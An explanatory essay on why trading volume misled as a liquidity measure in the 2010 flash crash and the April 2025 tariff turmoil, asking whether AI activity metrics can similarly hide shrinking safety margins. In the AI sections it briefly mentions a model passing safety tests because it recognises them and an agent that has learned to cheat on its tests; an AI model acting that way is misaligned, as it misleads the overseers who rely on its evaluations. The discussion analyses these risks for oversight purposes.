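# Trading volume as a misleading sign of liquidity, and whether activity metrics mislead about AI safety in the same way

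## Volume, liquidity and safety margins

Trading volume is the number of shares or contracts that change hands in a period. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Investors often take high volume as a sign of liquidity, which was a serious mistake in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, and volume rose while the orders that could absorb selling almost vanished. Companies judge AI systems by similar counts, such as requests served, tasks closed, code merged and tests passed. The question is whether a rise in those counts can hide a loss of safety in the same way.

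### Reading an order book

Most exchanges bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people will buy (bids) and sell (asks), with the quantity they want to trade at each price. The following example compares the bids for a stock on two invented days, with the lowest ask at $10.01 on both.

| Calm day | Thin day |
|---|---|
| 400 shares at $9.99 | 100 shares at $9.99 |
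| 600 shares at $9.98 | 200 shares at $9.90 |
| 500 shares at $9.95 | 700 shares at $9.50 |
| 800 shares at $9.93 | 500 shares at $9.39 |

On both days the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, is two cents, and the midpoint between them is $10.00. Market depth, the quantity of orders waiting at or near the current price, is much lower on the thin day. Within five cents of the midpoint, buyers have bid for 1,500 shares on the calm day and 100 on the thin one.

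A fund now sells 1,000 shares at once. On the calm day, its order uses up the top two bids at an average of about $9.98 and leaves $9.95 as the best bid, so the midpoint falls by two cents. On the thin day, the same order uses up three bids at an average of about $9.63 and lowers the midpoint by 30 cents. *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, in the London Review of Books, explains that traders call this slippage. Big institutions limit it with execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into slices and determine when to send each one.

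Economists describe the same effect as price impact, which is how far the price moves for a given net amount of buying or selling:

price change = coefficient × net order flow

Net order flow is the volume of trades started by buyers minus the volume of trades started by sellers. In the example, the coefficient is 2 cents per thousand shares on the calm day and 30 cents on the thin one. *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, treats liquidity as the cost of turning an asset into cash quickly and tracks it by spread, depth and price impact.

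Volume was 1,000 shares on both days. Each of those trades took an order out of the book, so volume is partly a record of depth that traders have already consumed, and it doesn't show whether anyone has replaced that depth. Volume also adds up trades regardless of direction, so it includes trades that pass the same position around without anyone finally absorbing it. If one dealer sells 1,000 shares to another and buys them back five times, volume rises by 10,000 shares. If the first dealer starts every trade, net order flow across all ten is zero.

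### Why people trust volume anyway

Volume is popular as a measure of liquidity partly because it is simple and the press reports it regularly, and partly because more active markets do tend to be more liquid, according to Fleming's *Measuring Treasury Market Liquidity* (2003). In the market for US government debt, for example, the most recently issued Treasury securities make up less than 4 percent of the debt outstanding but 65 percent of daily trading, and a security becomes harder to trade once newer issues replace it, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Liquidity Fades as Treasuries Age* (2026). Trading also picks up around the turn of the month, and price impact falls at the same time. Liberty Street Economics tentatively attributes this to index-tracking funds that rebalance on a schedule. Dealers can anticipate that kind of trading and prepare for it.

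The link between volume and liquidity is weaker than it seems, however. Johnson (2008), in *Volume, liquidity, and liquidity risk*, observes that the two seem unrelated over time, although intuition and many theoretical models predict easier trading in active markets. In an interview with the Illinois News Bureau, Johnson compared this intuition to the housing market, where people assume that a house will sell faster when many houses are selling. In financial markets, a burst of volume may instead be a crowd "piling in or out". Comparisons between stocks also give the link limited support. *Liquidity, Volume, and Volatility* finds that among large stocks, spreads are mostly unrelated to volume, even after allowing for differences in volatility.

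### Seven measures of the Treasury market

Fleming's study is the most useful evidence here because it compares trading volume with other measures of liquidity on the same data. Fleming, an economist at the New York Fed, used quotes and trades from the market where Treasury dealers trade with one another through brokers, from the end of 1996 to March 2000. The study compared seven measures: trading volume, trading frequency (the number of trades), the bid-ask spread, quote size (the quantity on offer at the best prices), trade size, the price impact coefficient, and the difference in yield between the newest securities and slightly older ones.

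There is no true measure of liquidity to compare the seven measures against, so Fleming proposed three criteria for judging them. A good measure should directly quantify the cost of trading and move in line with what market participants report about liquidity. It should also be easy to calculate and understand, and available in real time. The spread does well on all three criteria. Price impact does well on the first two, but calculating it takes a lot of data and a regression. Volume does well on the third but is weak on the first two.

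Participants called the market illiquid both when volume was low and when it was high. Volume dropped in the last weeks of each year, when dealers were short-staffed and unwilling to take on new positions. It peaked in late October 1997, when share prices fell sharply, and again in the financial turmoil of autumn 1998. Spreads and price impact jumped during both peaks.

For the two-year Treasury note, the weekly correlation between volume and the price impact coefficient was 0.60. Each trade tended to move the price more in busier weeks. The correlation between volume and quote size was −0.44, so dealers also tended to quote smaller sizes when trading was heavy. For the other securities, the correlations were often inconsistent and close to zero, which means high volume can't simply be read as a warning of poor liquidity.

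Fleming's principal-components analysis, which splits the joint movement of several series into uncorrelated patterns, helps explain why. In the largest pattern, which accounts for about 54 percent of the variation in the two-year note's measures, volume rises together with spreads and price impact while quote sizes shrink. In the next, which accounts for about 17 percent, volume rises and the other measures mostly point to slightly better liquidity. An observer who sees only that volume has risen therefore cannot tell which pattern is under way.

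When heavy trading coincides with poor liquidity, volatility is the most likely common cause. Heavy trading tends to accompany large price swings. Liberty Street Economics' *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (2025) explains that these swings make holding a position riskier for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, so they widen their spreads and post less depth.

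The data cover one market over a little more than three years, and the brokers included handled only about 42 percent of trading between dealers by early 2000. Depth can also mislead. On the morning of 4 March 1999, the visible bid for the five-year note was $1 million, but after a seller took it, the two sides negotiated the trade up to $18 million at the same price. The screen had shown far less than the market could absorb. Still, the central finding has support from elsewhere. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017), a mathematical study of very brief price collapses in single securities, lists as a key observation that these collapses happen in both heavy and light trading. During a 30-second collapse in a WisdomTree fund in November 2012, volume reached nearly eight times the fund's normal daily total.

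### What would count as depth for an AI system

The counterpart of liquidity in AI is the safety margin, which is how much more load, error or misbehaviour a system and its overseers can absorb before harm results. It is less tangible than an order book, but it takes at least three concrete forms.

Spare checking capacity is one safety margin. If a team can properly review 100 pieces of AI output a day and 60 arrive, it has room for 40 more. If 95 arrive, it has room for only five, even though it completes more reviews that day. The problem is worse with AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools, because they can produce work or take actions much faster than people can check them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among its concerns.

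Another is the share of errors that checkers catch. The errors that get through are:

escaped errors = output × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a team submits 1,000 code changes a month, 2 percent of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the faulty ones. Two faulty changes get through. If output triples at the same fault rate and the hurried reviewers catch only 60 percent, 24 get through. A chart of merged code would show output roughly tripling, but not the twelvefold rise in escaped faults.

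The last form is how well a test predicts behaviour in use. A model that passes 99 safety tests out of 100 has a comfortable margin if it behaves the same way with real users, but a much smaller one if it behaves well because it recognises the tests. A pass can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Reid and colleagues point out that evaluators often measure whether an agent can succeed under given conditions, but in many settings what matters is whether it succeeds consistently over repeated trials.

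These forms are measured in different units, and nobody has a formula for combining them. They are also harder to observe than market depth. An exchange can display its order book at any moment, but a review team does not know how many errors it has missed.

### Three conditions for a true analogue

Plenty of metrics are poor without being poor in the way that volume was in 2010. Neither finance nor AI research supplies a standard test for telling the cases apart, so the comparison needs one of its own. Three conditions, taken from the market case, have to hold together:

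1. Activity and capacity normally move together. Otherwise nobody would have had good reason to trust the metric in the first place.
2. Stress raises the activity while using up the capacity. A metric that merely becomes noisy under pressure, or falls along with capacity, fails in a more ordinary way.
3. A decision relies on the activity figure. If nobody acts on it, a misleading chart does little damage.

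Markets only partly meet the first condition. It holds when comparing new Treasuries with old ones and for the turn of the month, but Johnson's results suggest that it does not generally hold over time. Fleming's high-volume episodes give the second condition better support. Borio (2000), in *Market liquidity and stress*, warns more generally that some factors that help liquidity in normal times can make it more vulnerable under stress.

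The third condition is easy to establish because traders are routinely instructed to sell in proportion to volume. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) discusses an algorithm with orders to trade about 9 percent of market volume regardless of price or time, and says that instructions to follow 20 percent are usual. Under such an order, the seller sells twice as fast when volume doubles. This has little effect on prices in a deep market, but in a thin one the seller speeds up when the market is least able to absorb the sales.

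### Nobody has to be gaming the metric

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In such cases the measure fails because people optimise it, as when call centre agents who are rewarded for short calls hang up on difficult customers.

The failure in the flash crash does not require that step. Traders who pass contracts to one another to reduce their own risk raise the volume figure without trying to. The measure fails because conditions change, even if nobody's motives do. Some writers stretch Goodhart's law to cover any proxy that breaks down outside its usual range, which would include the market case. The narrower reading is more useful here because gaming and changed conditions call for different remedies. Keeping a metric secret or changing it often can discourage gaming,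 but neither would have helped a selling program that treated heavy trading as a sign of a deep market. That program needed direct information about depth or price impact.

The two failures can occur together. An AI agent that has learned to cheat on its tests inflates its score, and a large volume of such work may also exhaust the people who check it.

### The flash crash in AI writing

AI researchers have cited the flash crash for years, but mostly as an example of a cascade, in which one automated action triggers others, which trigger more. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives it as an example of the destabilising feedback loops that agents could enter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it as a case study in unstable dynamics. It mentions that volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time on the previous day, but treats this as a feature of the turmoil. *Open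 Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the same case study and adds that autonomous agents might exploit imbalances like those in the crash more flexibly than trading algorithms did, or even cause them deliberately. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market collapsed in minutes after years in which automated trading had become entrenched. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) puts language-model traders into a simulated market and studies how their selling starts and deepens a crash.

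These accounts are accurate, and a cascade did occur, but they don't explain why a program kept selling faster into a market that could not absorb the sales. A systems-design paper, *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020), comes closer by classifying the crash as mainly a failure of information quality. It discusses the poor coordination of circuit breakers, the automatic halts that exchanges use, which let fast traders keep trading at any venue that had not paused.

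The clearest statement of the measurement problem is an older one, in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book on the risks of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Bostrom retells the crash in a boxed digression. One lesson he draws is that competent professionals can base an instruction on a "sensible-seeming and normally sound assumption", such as that volume measures liquidity, and that a program will keep following the instruction after the assumption has failed. He also cautions that the programs involved were not very sophisticated and that they posed a fundamentally different threat from superintelligence. The passage is an illustration and presents no data on AI systems.

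No direct test of the comparison appears to have been published. Researchers could run one by recording an activity metric and a safety margin on the same AI system, through quiet and overloaded periods, and checking whether the relation between them weakens or changes sign, much as Fleming did with volume and price impact.

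## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon, the most heavily traded US stock index future fell by more than 5 percent, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its earlier price. Two US regulators investigated the crash together: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staff published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The staff traced the fall to a large automated sale whose speed depended on trading volume.

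The futures contract was the E-mini S&P 500, which is worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or about $55,000 that day. Investors use it to bet on the whole US stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the electronic platform of CME Group, the Chicago exchange company, and a single order book holds every bid and ask. Investigators therefore had a complete record of the market where the crash began.

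All times here are Eastern. The exchange's documents use Central time, which is an hour earlier, and the published version of the main academic study wrongly labels the regulators' time of 2:32 as Central.

### An order with no limit on price or time

The seller was a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its share portfolio. The regulators did not name it, but Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, said in a statement that its funds had sold 75,000 E-minis that day. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Its managers feared that Europe's debt crisis would spread to the United States, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, a report in the futures trade press.

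The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it used one algorithm, set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Nine percent of the average volume came to about 1,330 contracts a minute between 2:30 and 2:35, and about 4,460 a minute between 2:40 and 2:45.

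The market was already under strain when the program started. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the final report, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5 percent by 2:30 that afternoon and an index of expected volatility was up 22.5 percent. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. The fund company was therefore about to sell about one and a half times as much as all the waiting buyers had offered to buy. New buyers arrive all the time, so this didn't prove that the market would fail to absorb the order, but it was a reason to sell slowly that the program couldn't take into account.

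### From 2:32 to 2:51

For the first nine minutes, buyers absorbed the selling. Some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long, built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, also bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. This moved part of the selling pressure into the stock market.

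Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of those contracts, competing with the fund company's program, and the E-mini fell by about 3 percent. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of the total volume. The extra volume raised the program's target, so it sold faster, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the price fell by another 1.7 percent. By 2:45:28 waiting buy orders were down to $58 million, or fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's depth. According to a 2011 draft of the academic study by Kirilenko and colleagues, the contract slid from 1,127.75 at 2:32 to 1,070.00 at 2:45:27, and then a burst of orders took it to 1,056.00 in about a second.

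The next trade would have moved the price another 6.5 points, outside the six-point range the exchange allowed, so its Stop Logic system halted trading for five seconds. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute, so volume was zero while the order book had a chance to refill. Trading reopened at 2:45:33 at 1,056.75, the price began to climb five seconds later, and by 3:06 it had reached 1,123.75.

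CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), which the exchange published four days after the crash, credits the halt with drawing in the orders that led to the rebound. The timing supports this, but a single event cannot show how much further the price would have fallen without the halt. Buyers may also have come simply because the contract was cheap.

The program kept running until 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the 13-minute fall, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes as prices recovered, or about 7,000 a minute, because volume was still very high.

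The table shows the exchange's volume figures alongside depth figures from a speech Gregg Berman gave that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). Berman was an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation.

| Five minutes from | E-minis traded | Buy orders waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | 73,880 | under 50,000 at the start |
| 2:35 | 161,723 | no figure given |
| 2:40 | 247,653 | about 15,000 at the start |
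| 2:45 | 276,094 | about 1,000 at the low |

The last row mostly covers the rebound, so the row above it gives a cleaner comparison. In the five minutes before 2:45, volume was more than three times its 2:30 level, while depth was falling from about 15,000 contracts to about 1,000. This is a plain example of the second of the three conditions, in which stress raises activity and uses up capacity.

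A program that watched the bid-ask spread or the nearest bids instead of volume would also have had little warning. Berman reported that depth within about a tenth of a percent of the current price stayed stable through the morning and most of the afternoon, and that the spread remained very tight even as prices dropped. The spread was the best measure in Fleming's study of Treasury securities. The orders that disappeared were further from the price, where few people could see them, because the exchange's public feed showed only ten price steps on either side of the last trade. Those ten steps covered 2.5 index points, and the contract fell by more than 70.

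A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically, and their staff had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real. Some firms widened their spreads and others stopped bidding. Procter & Gamble's share price was down 23 percent at one point and 36 percent a minute later, and almost 500,000 shares traded in the minute when the price hit its low.

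Trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 of these trades. But more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

### How trading 27,000 contracts absorbed only 200

Volume could rise while depth vanished because much of the trading was circular, with the same positions passing from firm to firm. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, and bought only about 200 net. The share of their trading that ended in a changed position was:

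200 ÷ 27,000 = 0.7 percent

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the same ratio was about 1.4 percent (2,000 contracts out of 140,000). An investor who buys and holds has a ratio of 100 percent.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (Journal of Finance, 2017), is the main academic study of the crash and explains why these firms kept so little. The researchers had the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded, and none carried an official label such as "market maker", so the researchers sorted them by behaviour.

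They classed an account as an intermediary if it met three tests over the three days before the crash:

- It traded at least ten contracts on one of the days.
- Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of its daily volume.
- Its position during the day typically strayed from that closing level by no more than 0.5 percent of its daily volume.

The 16 most active intermediaries were the "High Frequency Traders", and the other intermediaries, about 190 on a typical day, were the "Market Makers". Accounts that ended a day with a net position of at least 15 percent of their volume were "Fundamental" buyers or sellers. Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts in a day were "Small Traders", and the rest were "Opportunistic Traders", a group that includes arbitrageurs. Intermediaries kept their labels on 6 May however they traded that day, so the method does not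 assume that they behaved normally in the crash.

The High Frequency Traders together held at most about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers at most 1,500. In the 13 minutes of the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Even at their highest holdings, the two groups of intermediaries could together have taken less than a fifth of that gap. Opportunistic Traders took the rest, and a 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues reports that they bought 221,236 contracts and sold 189,790, a net purchase of about 31,400.

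The same limits applied on calm days, when nobody had reason to notice them. The High Frequency Traders could absorb only about 4,000 contracts, however many they traded, though their 34 percent share of volume in the three days before the crash could easily suggest that they could absorb a third of whatever arrived. Berman found something similar in shares, where 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar volume on 6 May. About half of their orders took liquidity, so they used up roughly as much as they provided.

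Part of this volume comes from a routine tactic. Suppose only 100 contracts remain at the best bid of 1,000.00 and the price is about to drop. A fast trader sells into those last bids and immediately posts a new bid one step lower, at 999.75. If others keep selling, the trader buys the 100 contracts back at that price and makes $1,250. Volume has risen by 200 contracts, the trader's position is unchanged, and the bids at 1,000.00 are gone. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the three days before the crash, High Frequency Traders accounted for 34 percent of the volume sold into bids, but 55 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before the bid fell.

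The study selected these accounts because they traded a lot and held little, so their ratio of net to gross trading was bound to be low on any day, and a low ratio is not alarming in itself. According to the 2014 draft, however, the ratio was far lower during the crash than on the three days before, especially in the final seconds.

The volume figure became misleading even though these firms, which produced much of it, were not behaving unusually. The link between their second-by-second position changes and price changes was statistically the same during the fall as on the earlier days. That link did change for the slower Market Makers, and the regulators found that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash.

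### When the seller follows volume

Circular trading did more damage because the fund company's program acted on the volume figure, so the third condition also holds. Kyle, a co-author of the academic study, writes in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the hot-potato trading sped up the 9 percent program, and that this probably increased the program's temporary effect on the price.

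A simple model shows how strong such a loop can be. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. Let *B* be the volume that other people would trade each minute anyway. The program sells *p* times the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells causes *m* further trades as intermediaries pass it on. Then:

volume this minute = B + p(1 + m) × volume last minute

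Volume settles at *B* ÷ (1 − *p*(1 + *m*)) if *p*(1 + *m*) is below 1, and otherwise keeps growing for as long as the program runs. When *p* is 0.09, this unending growth begins at an *m* of about 10. The table uses a *B* of 15,000 contracts a minute, close to the market's pace at 2:30.

| Further trades per contract sold (m) | Volume per minute settles at | Program sells per minute | Time to sell 75,000 at that pace |
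|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,500 | 1,480 | 51 minutes |
| 4 | 27,300 | 2,450 | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 78,900 | 7,110 | 11 minutes |
| 11 | never settles | keeps rising | – |

At an *m* of 4, the program sells about 1.65 times as fast as at 0, although no extra buyers have entered the market. The effect also grows faster than *m* does. Going from 0 to 4 further trades per contract adds about 1,000 contracts a minute to the program's sales, and going from 4 to 8 adds more than 4,600.

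Nobody has measured *m* for 6 May, and the model leaves out a good deal. For example, it holds *B* constant, but other investors were also selling heavily. According to the 2014 draft, Fundamental Sellers sold 94,101 contracts during the fall. The program accounted for 35,000 of these, and the others sold about 59,000, roughly seven times what the whole group usually sold at that time of day. Much of the rise in volume would therefore have happened without any loop.

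A sell program that takes 9 percent of volume will always finish with market volume at about 11 times its own size, because 1 ÷ 0.09 is about 11. This would be true even if its sales caused no further trades. The draft presents total volume of 14 times the program's size as the result of contracts passing from trader to trader, but that ratio doesn't measure the loop.

Simulation offers some support for the general point. HackerNoon's *How Trading Algorithms Can Trigger Flash Crashes*, a republished modelling study, simulates the crash and changes only the program's share of volume, the one setting that the fund company chose. A small share produced a limited crash, and within a certain range a larger share produced a deeper one. The result depends on how the simulated traders behave.

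### Did the order cause the crash?

The seller and the exchange both rejected the regulators' account. Waddell & Reed argued that its trades were about 1 percent of the day's volume, that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, and that the bid-ask spread widened for less than a second while it was selling. In a statement the day after the final report, CME Group (2010) said that investors were clearly pessimistic before the order arrived. It also pointed out that the seller sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising, and accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

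The first group of arguments makes the mistake of treating volume as liquidity. The order was 1.3 percent of the day's volume, but it was one and a half times the size of all the buy orders waiting when it began. In its statement, the exchange described the 9 percent rule as "designed to dynamically adapt to market liquidity", which is true only if volume measures liquidity. In its paper of 10 May, it also cited the E-mini's higher volume as one indicator that the contract was more liquid than SPY. This is evidence for the first condition, because people with every reason to understand the market took heavy trading as a sign of capacity even after the crash.

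The point about timing is stronger. If the program did most of its selling during the recovery and little during the steepest part of the fall, its trades can't have pushed the price down at each step. Berman accepted this but said the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. On this account, intermediaries soon bought as much as they were willing to hold and then began selling too, and longer-term buyers could not buy fast enough to absorb the selling.

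The 5 percent figure is also less surprising than it looks, because a program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume sells less than 9 percent of current volume whenever volume is rising. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, the program's share is 4.5 percent. Still, the figure means that other traders did nearly all of the selling in those last minutes. The order looks like a major contributor to the crash in a market that was already falling, but the evidence does not show that the crash would have been impossible without it.

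Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent orders that would execute immediately, and so never took bids out of the book. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets* examined the seller's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price, and half were limit orders, which specify a price.

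Normally, if heavy selling makes the E-mini cheap compared with SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes, so E-mini sellers can in effect draw on buyers in the stock market as well. Menkveld and Yueshen's main argument is that this link may have broken during the crash and the recovery, which would have left the E-mini market to absorb the selling alone. Arbitrage seems to have worked for at least part of the fall, since Opportunistic Traders took on 31,400 contracts. If it then failed near the end, that would help explain why the last few seconds were so much worse than the preceding minutes.

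This explanation differs from the regulators' about why depth collapsed, but volume is no better a guide to liquidity under it. Depth in the E-mini book depended partly on traders' ability to sell in another market, which a count of E-mini trades doesn't measure.

### Orders that were never meant to trade

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that he intended to cancel before they executed. According to the CFTC's complaint, his program placed several large sell orders a little above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they always looked about to trade but almost never did. On 6 May these orders were worth nearly $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. Sarao pleaded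 guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

Sarao's guilty plea established that he had faked orders, but his share of the blame for the crash is much less certain. The authorities argued that the fake orders gave other traders the impression of heavy selling and pushed the price down over more than two hours. But his program stopped at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash.

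Measuring liquidity by depth instead of volume does not fully solve the problem, because displayed depth can also mislead. It understated the real depth in Fleming's Treasury example, but Sarao's orders inflated it, since up to 29 percent of the displayed selling interest was false. A program that set its pace by displayed depth would have been open to this kind of manipulation. Price impact is harder to fake because it comes from actual trades, although a trader can observe it only after some of those trades have moved the price.

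### A warning measure built on volume

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) drew a more hopeful lesson from the volume data. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, they argued that a measure they call the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading (VPIN) had given hours of warning. VPIN is meant to detect when market makers are losing money to better-informed traders and may soon withdraw.

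The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume, for example one-fiftieth of an average day's trading each. It then estimates how much of each bucket came from buyers and how much from sellers, using price changes over short intervals such as a minute. If the price rose during an interval, the method counts most or all of that interval's volume as buying. VPIN is the average imbalance over the most recent buckets:

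VPIN = average of |buying − selling| ÷ bucket volume

VPIN would be 0 if buying and selling were equal in every bucket, and 1 if every bucket were entirely one-sided. It is more informative than raw volume because it takes account of direction. Its developers calculated that it was unusually high before noon on 6 May and reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30, two minutes before the fund company's program started.

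Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, disputed almost all of this. In their calculations, VPIN peaked after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-run volatility. They attributed most of its apparent predictive power to a mechanical link with the pace of trading.

The link comes from how the buckets fill. When trading is slow, a bucket takes many one-minute intervals to fill, and intervals of buying and selling largely cancel out. A single interval may fill a bucket when trading is fast. If each interval counts entirely as buying or entirely as selling, at random, the average imbalance is about 20 percent for a bucket of 16 intervals, 37.5 percent for a bucket of four, and 100 percent for a bucket of one. VPIN rises fivefold from the first case to the last, although buyers and sellers are equally active throughout.

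Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied that their critics had not tested the measure as they designed it, and the two sides still disagreed about how to classify trades. The dispute is hard to settle from a single crash because small changes in the method move the measure's peak from one side of 2:32 to the other. A measure that sensitive to its settings would have given a trader who needed a warning at 2:30 weak grounds for stopping a $4.1 billion sale.

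## Thin markets and language-model traders since 2025

Volume and depth diverged sharply again in April 2025, this time for days instead of minutes. On 2 April the US government announced higher tariffs than investors had expected, and share and Treasury prices swung widely until it postponed most of the tariffs on 9 April. Trading in futures and shares reached record levels while order books thinned. Liquidity then recovered without a collapse like that of 2010, so comparing the two episodes can help show when a gap between volume and liquidity does serious damage.

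### Treasury securities in April 2025

All three of the New York Fed's measures of Treasury liquidity worsened that month. Liberty Street Economics reports that spreads widened markedly, though less than in March 2020, and that depth at the best prices fell to its lowest level since the regional banking turmoil of March 2023. Price impact jumped on 2 April. The yield on the ten-year note rose from about 3.9 percent to 4.5 percent in just over two days from the evening of 6 April, as the note's price fell.

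Meanwhile, CME Group had the busiest month in its history, averaging 35.9 million contracts a day, according to Markets Media. Interest-rate contracts, which include Treasury futures, averaged 18.4 million a day, up 46 percent on a year earlier. But depth fell in one of the main Treasury futures. The DESK's *Eighty percent of liquidity disappeared from long bond future post 2 April* put the total value of orders within ten price steps of the market at $1 billion to $2 billion in late March, about $500 million just after the open on 7 April, and $250 million to $300 million by 9 April.

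When The DESK asked for comment, CME Group replied that its markets were operating with "exceptional resilience in a period of tremendous uncertainty and record volumes". This doesn't quite present the volumes as proof of liquidity, but CME had come closer to doing so in an earlier article about the COVID-19 period, carried by finews. It argued there that volume "becomes one of the core liquidity metrics" when volatility rises, because market makers replace their orders quickly in busy markets and the order book can therefore absorb more than it displays at any moment. This is a fair criticism of depth as a measure of liquidity, but volume doesn't distinguish trades against replaced orders at stable prices from trades made as prices fell through the book.

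A CME executive also said that the ability to handle record volumes "underscores our resilience", Markets Media reported. He was talking about the exchange's computers, which had processed more than 13 billion messages in a week. That is good evidence that the trading system can handle heavy load, but a seller can't judge from it how much buyers can absorb.

Liquidity improved quickly after the government postponed the tariffs. By late summer 2025, depth was at least as good as at any time since March 2022, and by early 2026 price impact was as low as at any time since 2021.

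*Order Flow Imbalances and Amplification of Price Movements* (Dobrev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on why heavy trading sometimes moves prices a lot and sometimes doesn't. These Federal Reserve Board economists examined bursts of trading in ten-year Treasury futures. On 7 and 9 April, five-minute volume reached roughly eight to ten times the previous month's average for that time of day. The table also includes a surge on 31 March, when investors were adjusting their portfolios at the end of the quarter.

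| Burst of trading | Depth | Net order flow | Price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, quarter-end adjustments | Normal | Large | Small |
| 7 April, rumour of a tariff pause and its denial | Low | Over $2 billion of net selling | Large |
| 9 April, official tariff pause | Low | Under $1 billion, in alternating directions | Much smaller |

The price moves fit the price impact formula. On 31 March the coefficient was low because the book was deep. On 9 April it was about as high as on 7 April, but buying and selling largely offset each other. The coefficient and the net flow were both large only on 7 April. Volume surged similarly on all three days, so a trader who watched only volume would have missed these differences.

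The net selling on 7 April faded over about ten minutes, while the fund company's program in 2010 kept selling for 19 minutes regardless of price. This difference may explain why 7 April did not turn into another flash crash, but there are too few episodes to confirm it.

### Record share trading over thin books

US investors traded a record 29.02 billion shares on Friday 4 April 2025. The following week, John Flood, a partner at Goldman Sachs, told clients that top-of-book depth in S&P 500 futures, the value of orders waiting at the best prices, had fallen below $2 million, effectively an all-time low. He had never seen a wider gap between volume and liquidity.

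Depth further from the price fell too. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* reports that E-mini orders within ten price steps on 10 April were barely a tenth of what they had been ten days earlier. Daily volume had risen from 1.02 million contracts on 25 March to 3.5 million on 7 April.

Neither depth nor volume measures what traders actually paid, which CME Group tried to estimate in a later study. Its analysts counted the different prices at which trades occurred in each second of E-mini trading. If heavy trading within a second covers only a few prices, the market is absorbing it well. They then compared the week of 7 April with the week of 17 March.

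Three measures of the same market gave very different impressions:

- Volume on 7 April was 99 percent above its average for the first quarter, which taken alone would suggest much better liquidity.
- Depth at the top three price levels fell by 27 percent in the week of 31 March and by another 68 percent by 7 April, leaving about 23 percent of the original amount.
- The estimated cost of trading $59 million in a second at the market open rose from 2.1 to 5.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or to about 2.6 times its earlier level.

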